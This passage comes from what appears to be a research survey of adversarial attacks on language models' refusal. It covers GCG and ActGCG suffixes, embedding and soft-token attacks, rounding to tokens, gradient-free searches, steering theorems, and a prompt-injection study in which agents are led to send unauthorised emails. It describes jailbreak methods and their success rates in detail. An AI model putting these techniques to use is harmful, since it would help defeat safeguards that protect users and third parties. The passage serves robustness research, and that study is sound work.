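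The sum runs over the four layers ℓ and the marker positions p. The discrete version minimises this loss with GCG's search, using 20 tokens, 250 rounds and 512 candidates per round. The soft version adjusts 20 free vectors with 150 gradient steps.

The first behaviour was answering English prompts in German. The vector was the mean activation on German question-and-answer pairs minus the mean on their English counterparts. Akar optimised a separate suffix for each of 30 test prompts and judged the outputs with a language-detection program, counting repetitive text as a failure.

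| German answers | Soft suffix | Discrete suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, strength 1.0 | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, strength 1.0 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, strength 2.0 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, strength 2.0 | 70.0% | 96.7% |

On Gemma at strength 1.0, the soft suffix worked for 29 of the 30 prompts and the discrete one for 16. The gap is large, although the discrete score varies with the seed and numerical precision. On Qwen the difference was only four prompts, which could be chance.

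At strength 2.0, the gap on Gemma shrank to two prompts. One plausible reason is that a token suffix gets only part of the way to its target. If a suffix aimed at strength 2.0 reaches about strength 1.0, the stronger target makes up for the shortfall.

On Qwen the order reversed, and the discrete suffix did better than the soft one. Akar attributes the soft suffix's drop to empty replies, and suspects that the stronger vector pushed the activations to values where the model could no longer produce text. Matching a target more closely only helps if the target produces the desired behaviour, so the discrete suffix may have done better because it couldn't match this one as closely.

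Akar tested the target vector directly on Gemma by adding it at the markers without any suffix. At strength 2.0, Gemma answered 27 prompts in German, compared with 26 for the discrete suffix and 28 for the soft one. Text alone could therefore do nearly as well as the internal edit on this task.

The loss also mattered. When Akar used ordinary GCG to make a fixed German opening sentence more likely, the attack succeeded on 36.7% of prompts on Gemma and 83.3% on Qwen. ActGCG succeeded on 86.7% and 96.7%. Both methods used the same token search, so a token attack can fail because of its objective. Akar tried only one German sentence, and another might have worked better.

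A single token suffix could also work on many prompts. Akar optimised one suffix on 20 prompts together and tested it on 30 new ones, where it produced German answers to 73.3% on Gemma, 80.0% on Qwen3 1.7B and 96.7% on Llama 3.2 3B. Halfway through another search on Gemma, a larger language model rewrote the unreadable suffix as fluent text before the search continued. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, success on new prompts rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, although the final loss was about the same. The plain search had therefore missed better token suffixes, so at least some of the shortfall came from the search rather than the vocabulary.

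Akar also measured how each prompt's suffix had shifted Gemma's activations at the markers, and averaged these shifts over the 30 prompts into one vector. Adding this vector without any suffix made Gemma answer 66.7% of prompts in German, and doubling the vector raised this to 80.0%. This suggests that the suffixes worked largely through the activations that ActGCG had targeted.

### ActGCG against refusal

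Akar computed the refusal vector from harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted it at strength 1.0. Akar tested this on 22 harmful requests from different categories and scored the responses with a list of refusal phrases and HarmBench's classifier.

| Model and method | Harmful by classifier | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, vector applied directly | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ActGCG | 27.3% | 90.9% |
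| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary GCG | 13.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ActGCG | 40.9% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary GCG | 50.0% | 100.0% |

The classifier labelled between 4.5% and 13.6% of replies without a suffix as harmful, depending on the model. On Gemma, the token suffix did slightly better than the direct edit at avoiding the refusal phrases on the list, but the classifier found harmful answers to 6 requests with the suffix and 11 with the edit. Imitating the edit's activations therefore suppressed the usual wording of a refusal but often failed to produce a harmful answer.

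The edit was a weak target. It changed only the markers in four layers, which is much narrower than removing the refusal direction everywhere. Increasing its strength to 1.5 left the classifier's figure at 50.0%, and increasing it to 2.0 lowered the figure to 40.9%.

ActGCG did better than ordinary GCG on Gemma but worse on Qwen, so targeting the activations linked to refusal did not always help. The search was also still improving after 250 rounds. Extending it to 500 raised the success rate measured by the classifier from 27.3% to 31.8% on Gemma and from 40.9% to 54.5% on Qwen.

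An alternative loss that matched only the angle between the activations and the steering vector widened the gap between the judges. On Gemma, none of the 22 replies contained a refusal phrase, but the classifier labelled only 22.7% of them harmful. When the loss used a single marker position, as in the original version of that method, the share labelled harmful was 4.5%.

Single suffixes optimised for many requests at once did not transfer well from one model to another. The Gemma 2 2B suffix drew harmful answers to 45.5% of its training requests on that model and to none of them on Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma 2 2B suffix for producing German answers also failed on the larger model, where it succeeded on only 5.0% of prompts, but other suffixes for German answers transferred much better. One optimised on Qwen3 1.7B produced German answers to 95.0% of its training prompts on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

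Akar ran soft suffixes only for German, so the thesis doesn't show how much of the shortfall on refusal comes from the restriction to tokens. The German results are also a poor basis for estimating this, because a user can ask for an answer in German in a few ordinary words, but no equally simple request turns off refusal.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* found a similar split between judges when it used GCG's search to reduce the projection onto the refusal direction itself. The experiment used Llama 2 7B and one suffix for all requests, and the most successful loss covered every layer and position.

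| Llama 2 7B | No refusal phrase | Harmful by Llama Guard | Harmful by HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Token search on the refusal projection | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The token attack works almost as well as removing the direction when measured by phrase matching, but achieves very little when measured by either classifier. The paper attributes the broader loss's advantage either to refusal being distributed over many layers and positions or to that loss's richer gradient. The search ran for only 200 rounds, so a longer one might have narrowed the gap between the token attack and removal.

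### Rounding a free vector to the nearest token

Akar also tried to turn finished soft suffixes into text by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine with it. None of the resulting suffixes produced a German answer, which is unsurprising given the idealised geometry. If a free vector points in an arbitrary direction, the best of 256,000 random tokens has a cosine of about 0.10 with it. Rounding then keeps about a tenth of the vector and adds a much larger component unrelated to the attack. Nothing in the optimisation keeps vectors near tokens unless the loss includes something that favours this.

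Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised one free vector to keep a reasoning model from finishing its answer, rather than to bypass refusal. On 50 mathematics problems, the vector made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reach the 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2% of the time without it. When they replaced the vector with the nearest token, the attack's loss typically returned to its value before optimisation.

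The researchers then tested whether training vectors to tolerate random noise would help them survive rounding. They used noise of up to ten times the typical spread of the numbers in the embedding table. The optimisation still converged, but every vector failed after rounding. Random noise is a weaker test than it seems, because most of it lies at right angles to the directions the attack depends on. The optimiser can also reduce the noise's effect by making the vector longer, which may take it further from any token.

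Zhang and colleagues also rounded the vector to the nearest token every 300 steps and continued optimising from there. The loss recovered after each rounding but jumped again at the next, and the jumps did not shrink. Using other distance measures did not help. They finally overwrote a token's embedding inside the model with the attack vector, which requires control over the model the victim runs.

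They also blended two successful vectors, found with different seeds, in varying proportions. The loss stayed low close to either vector, so small changes did not break the attack. When they rounded each point along the path to its nearest token, the loss was high everywhere, including at both ends. The nearest token evidently lay outside the small region in which the attack worked.

Vectors that stay close to real tokens have the opposite problem. Rounding them restores the original text, as it did in the attack by Li, Fung and colleagues. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) perturbed input embeddings for six tasks, including emotion classification and news summaries, and kept the total length of the perturbation within 0.1. The nearest token remained the original one at every position. Small changes of this kind can still do considerable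 harm. The mean task score of their basic model fell from 55.2 to 37.5 over five attacks, four of which perturbed embeddings.

### Mixtures of tokens and gradual hardening

Suffixes made of weighted averages of token embeddings, or mixtures, are an intermediate step between free vectors and text. *Steerable by Design* compared mixtures with free vectors in its attempts to undo steering towards a concept. When a prompt had steered the model, the share of the concept score that survived each attack was:

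| Model steered by a prompt | After free vectors | After mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45% | 51% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 34% | 50% |

Mixtures were somewhat weaker, even with four times as many optimisation steps, but they still removed about half of the steering. So vectors outside the vocabulary's range don't account for all of the strength of continuous attacks. Being able to adjust the mixture in small steps already helps considerably.

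The final step to real tokens can still remove nearly all of an attack's effect. The same paper tested this on its own model, MANCELLE-3B, which has a separate input channel for steering and is designed to resist such attacks. Across 20 concepts, 77% of the steering survived attacks with free input embeddings, 90% survived mixtures of tokens, and 99% survived when each mixture was replaced by its most heavily weighted token. Because the attack on this model was already weak, the test is poor evidence of how much a strong mixture attack would lose. But it does show that rounding can weaken an attack even when its inputs lie within the vocabulary's region. For example, an equal blend of two tokens lies halfway between them, so replacing it with either one moves the input by half the distance between them.

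Soft-GCG, from *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tries to avoid this last jump by hardening the mixtures gradually. At each position it holds an adjustable score φ_v for every token v in the vocabulary and turns the scores into weights:

w_v = exp((φ_v + n_v)/τ) / Σ_u exp((φ_u + n_u)/τ)

The random noise n_v encourages exploration, and the temperature τ controls how evenly the weight spreads across tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1 and no noise. At τ = 2, the first token has a weight of 62%. At τ = 0.1, it has more than 99.99%. Soft-GCG starts with a high temperature and lowers it during the optimisation, so the mixtures approach single tokens while the gradient can still correct the resulting errors. At the end, it takes the token with the highest score at each position.

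On Llama 2 7B, Soft-GCG had a higher success rate than GCG and took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG. Adding rounds of GCG at the end didn't help. This suggests that continuous optimisation can lead to effective tokens if it approaches them gradually. The evidence is limited because the long runs produced only one suffix per configuration and success was judged only by a list of refusal phrases. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the attack's effect was lost in the final rounding to tokens.

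An earlier method, PEZ, optimizes free vectors but rounds them to the nearest tokens at every step. It runs the model on those tokens and applies the resulting gradient to the free vectors. In the same paper's tests, PEZ did worse than Soft-GCG as a jailbreak.

Soft-GCG's measured success fell with model size in the Gemma 3 family, from 100% at 270 million parameters to 57.7% at 1 billion, 33.6% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. Larger models may refuse more robustly, but the 100% figure is unreliable because the smallest model's output had become incoherent, and incoherent text rarely contains a refusal phrase.

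## Can any prompt reproduce an edit to the refusal direction?

A token attack may fall short of an edit to the activations because the search missed a good suffix, or because no suffix can do what the edit does. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a limit of the second kind. They show that adding a steering vector to a model's activations produces activations that no prompt can exactly reproduce in the unedited model, with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts. The proof rules out only an exact match, so a prompt might still come close to the edited activations or have the same effect on the answer.

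### Different prompts give different activations

The proof builds on a theorem about unedited models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation at their last positions. A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output.

The argument treats the activations of fixed prompts as functions of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth, these functions are real-analytic, meaning that they equal a power series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. So one setting of the weights at which two prompts' activations differ, called a witness, is enough to show that the prompts almost never collide.

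Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and prompts A and B have the activations θ and θ². These are equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being exactly either value. The probability stays zero after training because a step of gradient descent can't map a region of weights with positive volume to a set with zero volume. Two prompts can still have the same activation by design, for example if someone gives two tokens the same embedding.

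Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real models. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits caused no collisions either.

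The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations at one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and repeats the process for each following token. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts.

### Random, difference-of-means and adversarial vectors

A model's context window limits the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation off its point, and a prompt could reproduce the steered activation only if it landed exactly on another of these points. If some steered activations match no prompt, the map from prompts to activations is not surjective onto the steered activations, which explains the title of the paper by Mishra and colleagues.

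They add a vector v at every position of a layer and ask whether the steered activation of a prompt s can equal the ordinary activation of a prompt s′. The squared distance between the two is real-analytic, so the proof again needs only a witness where that distance is nonzero.

For a random v, injectivity provides the witness at v = 0, where the distance is between two ordinary prompts. In the one-weight model, adding v to A's activation gives B's only if v = θ² − θ. This equation describes a curve in the plane of θ and v, and a random point has probability zero of lying on it.

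A difference-of-means vector is harder to handle because it depends on the same weights. If B were the only harmful prompt used to compute it and A the only harmless one, v would always be θ² − θ, and steering A would always give B. The theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two prompts on each side, with varied lengths and tokens. Suppose we add a harmful prompt C with activation θ³ and a harmless prompt D with activation θ⁴. The gap between steered A and B is then

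θ + v − θ² = θ(1 − θ)(1 + θ²)/2

which is zero only at θ = 0 and θ = 1.

One assumption doesn't fit the usual refusal direction. It requires that no token appear at the same position in all the harmful prompts, or in all the harmless ones. But chat prompts all begin and end with the same markers, and Arditi and colleagues computed the direction at the closing markers. This probably doesn't matter, because the assumption is meant to exclude cases such as harmful prompts all ending in one token and harmless prompts all ending in another, and the chat markers are the same in both sets.

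The theorem also covers only adding or subtracting a fixed vector, whereas removing the component along r̂ subtracts a different amount from each activation. A similar argument should still apply, because removal makes the projection onto r̂ exactly zero, and an ordinary prompt would do that only for exceptional weights.

Finally, someone could choose v so that the steered activation of s equals the activation of s′ at one position. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the same vector is added at the next position, the two activations almost surely differ there. An edit that used a different vector at each position could match s′ throughout.

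### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues then looked for matching prompts on Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They subtracted the refusal vector on ten harmful prompts and added a vector for an "evil" persona on ten other prompts. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered activations, for every model and prompt.

This failure is less informative than it sounds. The first activation depends only on the first token, so no later text can change it. To reproduce the steered activation there, one of about a hundred thousand possible tokens would have to produce it on its own. An attacker doesn't need a match at that position and can instead try to match the activations at the markers after the request.

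When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model refused as usual. Stronger steering didn't bring the activations closer to other tokens. This search covered only prompts of the same length as the original.

To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 harmful requests with steered answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. In the other models, the distance rose little, if at all. They conclude that the examples break refusal by a different mechanism from steering.

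The distances can't establish that. The baseline was the same request without any examples, and a long harmless text might have moved the activations just as far. The total distance from the steered activation can also grow while the refusal projection falls. Suppose the first coordinate is the projection, the ordinary activation is (4, 0) and the steered one is (0, 0). A prompt that produces (0.5, 6) has removed most of the projection, but its distance from the steered activation has grown from 4 to about 6.0. Some of the successes were also doubtful. In one sample, Llama answered a hacking request with a program to promote a secure network, and the response contained no refusal phrase.

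In a smaller but clearer experiment, Llama 3.2 1B was told to copy an answer generated with steering, which was shown in the prompt. It reproduced the answer word for word, but its activations differed from those in the steered run, so identical text can come from different internal states.

The researchers also optimised 1 to 15 free vectors placed before the request, and these didn't reproduce the steered answers either. The theorem doesn't cover free vectors, and a different theorem suggests that the search was at fault. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers can produce any output vectors if the input vectors are free at every position. Each layer of such a model normalises its input x, processes it and adds the result back:

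y = x + f(LN(x))

Normalisation (LN) keeps the input to f within a fixed range, so the output of f has some maximum length M. To reach a target y, we need an x that equals y − f(LN(x)). This expression always lies within M of y, so it maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point, which is the x we need. A stack of such layers can therefore also reach any target.

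Restricting the attacker to tokens therefore matters for exact equality in principle as well as in practice. An attacker who controls only a suffix is more limited than the one in the theorem. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that an input may exist even if no one can find it efficiently.

### Exact, approximate and behavioural reachability

Let h\* be the steered activations at a chosen set of layers and positions. "A prompt can reproduce the edit" could mean any of the following:

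- **Exact reachability:** some prompt s gives h(s) = h\*.
- **Approximate reachability:** some prompt gives |h(s) − h\*| ≤ ε, for a stated tolerance ε.
- **Behavioural reachability:** some prompt makes the model answer as the steered model does, according to a stated judge, whatever the activations.

The theorem rules out only a prompt that exactly reproduces the steered activations. It gives no minimum distance between a prompt's activations and the steered ones, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close they can be to future work. They also write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, which is a much stronger claim than the one they prove.

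Exact equality of activations is too strict a test to separate edits from text. By injectivity, two paraphrases of a question never share an activation, even if the model gives both the same answer. Failing to reproduce an activation exactly therefore does not imply a different effect.

A near match can be enough because the model's output depends continuously on its activations. Suppose the steered model's next token leads every other token by at least m logits, and no logit changes by more than K per unit of distance from h\*. If h\* includes everything that the later layers use, any activations at a distance of less than m/(2K) from it give the same token. With m = 2 and K = 0.5, that distance is 2.

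Whether a prompt can reproduce the edit depends on how much of the activation it has to match. Gemma 2 2B has about 256,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁸, possible 20-token suffixes. Placing a point within half the radius of every location in a 2,304-dimensional ball takes at least 2²³⁰⁴ points, which is more than 10⁶⁹³. Most whole activations are therefore far from anything a 20-token suffix can produce. There are enough 129-token prompts to meet this bound, but their activations may not be spread evenly enough to cover the ball. The refusal projection, however, is a single number. If the projections of 10¹⁰⁸ suffixes span the required range, many of them should lie extremely close to any chosen value.

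A suffix that reproduces steered behaviour therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. For example, Akar found suffixes for German answers by minimising a distance that didn't have to reach zero.

Steering and prompting can produce the same behaviour through activations that are far apart. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They compared this with prompts containing correct examples, which produce the same behaviour. The effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations with correct and with shuffled examples. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they did very little. The researchers chose both settings because steering worked well there, so the ratios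 may not be typical. They are probably smaller for refusal, since r is itself the difference between two averages of natural activations.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, studied the reverse question of whether an edit can imitate a prompt. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of the request has weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token has weight 3 and value 6. Changing the first token's weight to 4 and its value to (1·2 + 3·6)/4 = 5 has the same effect as adding the second. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, adding a single vector to the token's activation can make both changes. The match is exact for one head and one input to it. For other inputs, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the set on which the match holds, and measurements on OLMo 3 7B showed a similar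 gradual rise. These results show that text and edits can have nearly the same effect on part of a model's computation, but not that every edit has a matching prompt.

Prompts may be especially bad at reproducing an edit that adds the same vector at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction to be sycophantic shifts a model's activations, and found large shifts at some tokens and almost none at others. A prompt might still match an edit at the few positions that matter most. When Zhu and Zhu edited activations at only the last token of a harmful prompt, OLMo began a refusal and continued it without further steering. However, their edit induced refusal, and removing refusal may require editing more than one token.

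### A model that resists a simple attack but not steering

Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with a simple prompt attack meant to make the reply start with an affirmative word. They counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

| Model | No attack | Simple prompt attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
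| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B after latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave safely while its hidden activations are perturbed. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), models trained with a version of LAT had the best average resistance to five prompt attacks. The last row of the table gives better evidence than the theorem does that success with steering need not carry over to prompts, because the row concerns behaviour.

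Other prompts may still work on a model even if one simple attack scores 0%. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested three openly available defences, including a LAT-trained Llama 3 8B. On each one, human testers in longer conversations succeeded at least 19.6 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined.

Steering may still work on such models because LAT leaves refusal concentrated in a few directions. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from three versions of Llama 2 7B, computing it separately for each. The LAT version then refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original chat model 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The third version, trained against perturbed embeddings, refused 38.1%.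 In the LAT version, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original.

Across many models, however, those more vulnerable to attacks that need internal access also tend to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 open models with free embeddings and with a combination of six prompt-based methods, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the two success rates. But plain harmful requests, with no attack, predicted the models' ranking under the prompt attacks even better than the embedding attack did. The correlation may therefore reflect how thoroughly developers trained each model to refuse, and it doesn't show that the two kinds of attack work through the same mechanism.

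## What changes when the token search has no gradients?

Without gradients, a token search has to try changes at random and test each one. For attacks on refusal, this has made surprisingly little difference. On Llama 2 7B, a simple random search succeeded about as often as GCG with the same number of tests. GCG did much better on a harder task, making a model output arbitrary tokens. Both kinds of search keep whatever improves the score, so a successful attack may have little to do with the refusal direction.

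### Propose, score, keep

In each round of a gradient-free search, the program proposes candidate suffixes, runs the model on each to get a score, and keeps the best as the starting point for the next round. The score might be the probability of an affirmative opening or a judge's rating of the reply. An experimenter who can read the activations could also use their projection onto the refusal direction.

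Methods differ mainly in how they propose candidates. Blind sampling draws every suffix from scratch and ignores earlier scores. Local random search changes one or a few tokens of the current suffix. Evolutionary search keeps a population of suffixes and alters and recombines the better ones to produce more.

A token search can do much better if it builds on earlier results instead of sampling blindly. Suppose each of a suffix's 20 tokens independently lowers the score by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total reduction has a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5, and the best of 1,000 blind samples lowers the score by about 14.5 on average. A local search could instead use the 1,000 tests to try 50 tokens at each position. The best of 50 lowers the score by about 2.25 on average, so the total reduction is about 20 × 2.25 = 45. In a real model the tokens interact,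 which can make this advantage smaller.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used random local search for jailbreaking in 2024. According to *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, their program searched for a suffix within a long handwritten template tailored to the model, and it succeeded on 82% of requests on Llama 2 7B. The template made it hard to tell how much the search contributed. AutoDAN, an evolutionary method, starts from human-written prompts. Its success rate ranged from 2.4% on Llama 2 to 90.2% on Vicuna.

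RAILS uses no human-written prompts. It starts from a meaningless string and tests 1,024 random variants per round. The first success took an average of 12 rounds (about 12,000 variants) on Vicuna and 173 rounds (about 177,000 variants) on Llama 2.

### Equal budgets on Llama 2

The RAILS paper directly compares its method with GCG on Llama 2 7B. Each method could test up to 250,000 suffixes of 20 tokens, and a classifier judged one reply per request. The core RAILS search succeeded on 42 ± 4% of requests and GCG on 45 ± 5%. Other percentages in the paper are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, so the 3-point difference would be about one request.

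The full version of RAILS reached 80%, mainly because of how it chooses among the suffixes it has tested. It picks 100 of them, half with the lowest loss and half from random rounds of the search. It then generates replies and keeps the suffixes whose replies a validation classifier labels harmful. With this selection, even a single final attempt per request succeeded 78% of the time. GCG also tests thousands of suffixes, but the comparison doesn't include GCG with the same selection step, so the difference between 80% and 45% doesn't measure the value of gradients.

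Selection helps so much because a low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. In one sample, Llama 2 began with the affirmative word the search was optimizing for, but then declined the request in the same sentence.

In the comparison by Li, Fung and colleagues, success on Llama 2 fell from 38% with GCG to 6% with BEAST. BEAST scored 0% on Llama 2 in the results that the RAILS paper cites, compared with 42% for the core random search. Much of the fall is therefore probably due to BEAST's design, and other gradient-free methods can do much better.

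### Random proposals inside GCG

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, isolated the effect of gradients more cleanly. They kept GCG's procedure and settings but proposed random tokens instead of the ones the gradient ranked highest. The attack was a prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the instruction, such as sending an unauthorised email.

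The agent ran on Qwen3 4B. Each run adjusted 30 tokens placed around the instruction over 800 rounds of 256 candidates, about 205,000 in total. Random proposals succeeded in about 33% of trials and gradient-based proposals in about 25%. With four seeds per task, random proposals succeeded at least once on about 67% of the 40 tasks, and gradient-based ones on about 50%. This difference of roughly seven tasks is weak evidence that random proposals are better, but it suggests that gradients didn't help much here.

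Hofer and colleagues suspect that the loss is too irregular for local gradients to help. Cardoso and colleagues found systematic errors in the gradient in their own search, and such errors may also keep directing GCG towards the same unhelpful tokens. The result may not hold for refusal, because an agent can follow a planted instruction that it had no tendency to refuse.

A language model can also write the proposals. In the same study, a method called TAP had GPT-5 write injections and revise them after seeing the agent's response. Across all four task domains, TAP succeeded in 44.6% of trials on Qwen3 4B, compared with 23.0% for GCG. So good proposals can matter more than access to gradients. TAP's injections often imitated messages from someone in authority, whereas GCG's were mostly strings of unrelated tokens, so the two may well have worked differently inside the model.

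### When the gradient is only a rough guess

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* predicts gradients by applying a linear formula to the model's hidden activations. The predictions were rough, with an average cosine of about 0.4 with the true gradient in one test on embeddings. Their inaccuracy made little difference to GCG but greatly weakened an attack on the embeddings.

| Success on HarmBench | True gradient | Predicted gradient |
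|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack, Qwen2.5 3B | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Embedding attack, Llama 2 7B | 49.3% | 15.4% |
| GCG, Qwen2.5 3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| GCG, Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |

The embedding attack took ten steps within a size limit, and each step followed the gradient directly, so errors could accumulate. GCG tests its shortlisted candidates before choosing one, so poor suggestions wasted some compute but were rarely chosen. GCG with predicted gradients is still not gradient-free, because the researchers fitted the prediction formula to true gradients beforehand.

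The same paper includes a blind baseline that appends one random suffix to each request without any search. It succeeded on 5.9% of requests on Qwen2.5 3B and 8.1% on Llama 2 7B. These figures show that GCG's success, at least on Qwen2.5, doesn't come merely from appending nonsense. The baseline can't isolate the gradient's contribution, because it also lacks GCG's repeated testing and selection. GCG ran for only 25 rounds, so a longer run might have widened its lead.

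Repeated blind sampling is a stronger baseline. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares GCG with RandomToken, which draws many random suffixes. The target models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacks tried to make them choose the wrong label.

| Undefended classifier | RandomToken | GCG |
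|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 99% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 73% | 97% |

The first two classifiers were so fragile that almost any search would have worked. GCG's advantage over RandomToken was clearer after adversarial training. GCG did better on 11 of the 12 hardened classifiers, and on one version of Llama 3.1 8B it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 8% for RandomToken. Part of this advantage must come from GCG's step-by-step search, because RandomToken lacks that as well as gradients.

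### A task where gradients matter

The best evidence for the value of gradients comes from a task unrelated to refusal. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 attack methods on forcing a model to output ten randomly chosen tokens. Each method had to find a 15-token input, with a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At 25 tokens per pass, that is enough to run a 7-billion-parameter model about 290,000 times, which is close to the budget in the RAILS comparison. The methods had the following average losses over five models, where lower is better:

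| Method | Gradients | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 4.43 |
| PGD, which optimises mixtures of tokens | Yes | 4.44 |
| LLS, an evolutionary search | No | 10.51 |
| Random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues | No | 12.33 |
| RAILS | No | 13.01 |
| Best-of-N, adapted to a local search | No | 15.73 |

The gradient-free methods made very little progress. On Qwen2.5 7B, RAILS reached a loss of 12.7 and the random search 12.0, while GCG, which uses gradients, reached 7.6. These losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, a model that gave equal probability to each of Qwen2.5's roughly 152,000 tokens would have a loss of ln(152,000) ≈ 11.9, which is lower than both gradient-free results.

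Two gradient-based methods, Reg-Relax and COLD-Attack, had the worst average losses in the benchmark, at 16.48 and 17.77, so using gradients did not guarantee success. The benchmark also removed features designed for jailbreaking, including the template used by Andriushchenko and colleagues. RAILS's final selection by a harm classifier has no role in this task either.

The contrast with refusal probably reflects the difficulty of the target. A chat model already gives some probability to an affirmative opening, and many different suffixes can raise it. A string of ten random tokens starts out far less likely. Suppose 1% of random swaps improve the current suffix, and the gradient's shortlist triples this to 3%. In a batch of 256, the chance of finding at least one improvement is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92% with random proposals and over 99.9% with the shortlist. If only 0.01% of random swaps help and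 the shortlist again triples the rate, the chances are 2.5% and 7.4%, so the shortlist finds an improvement almost three times as often. On this account, gradients matter most when improvements are rare, as they would be on difficult targets and late in a search.

Gradients also take little compute for an attacker who has the weights. By the usual estimate, a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. If GCG tests 512 candidates per round, the forward and backward passes for the gradient add less than 1% to the compute. Searching without gradients is mainly useful to attackers who can see a model's logits but not its weights. It also lets them optimise one string against several models with different vocabularies.

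### Does discreteness cost more than the missing gradient?

Restricting attacks on refusal to real tokens seems to weaken them more than the lack of gradients does. On Llama 2, Li, Fung and colleagues found a gap of about 12 points between free vectors and GCG. At equal budgets, GCG and random search differed by 3 points. The two gaps come from different sets of requests and different judges, so it is uncertain which is larger.

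Results on hardened models also support this. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tested several defences against attacks on the embeddings of a request. The attacks essentially always succeeded unless the researchers made them ignore small gradient values. Token attacks, by contrast, often fail on hardened models.

But this order can't be a general rule. In *Claudini*, GCG and the gradient-free methods all had to find real tokens, and the gap between them was very large. How much an attack loses by being restricted to real tokens also depends on having gradients. In the predicted-gradient experiment, free vectors lost much of their advantage when the gradient was poor.

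*P(Yes)* (2026) studied problem solving rather than attacks. It used a language model to score complete answers and found that discrete search beat gradient ascent on all four combinations of model and test set. It compared the methods by the number of answers checked, which leaves out some of the compute.

### How a search can miss the refusal direction

Even a search that uses the refusal projection as its score can give a misleading result. Suppose random suffixes change the projection by normally distributed amounts. The lowest of 1,000 draws lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so if the standard deviation is 0.5, the search finds a suffix that lowers the projection to about 1.6 below the mean. The same calculation applies to a random direction. A fall in the refusal projection is therefore little evidence of a specific effect on refusal unless it is larger than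 the fall the same search achieves on other directions.

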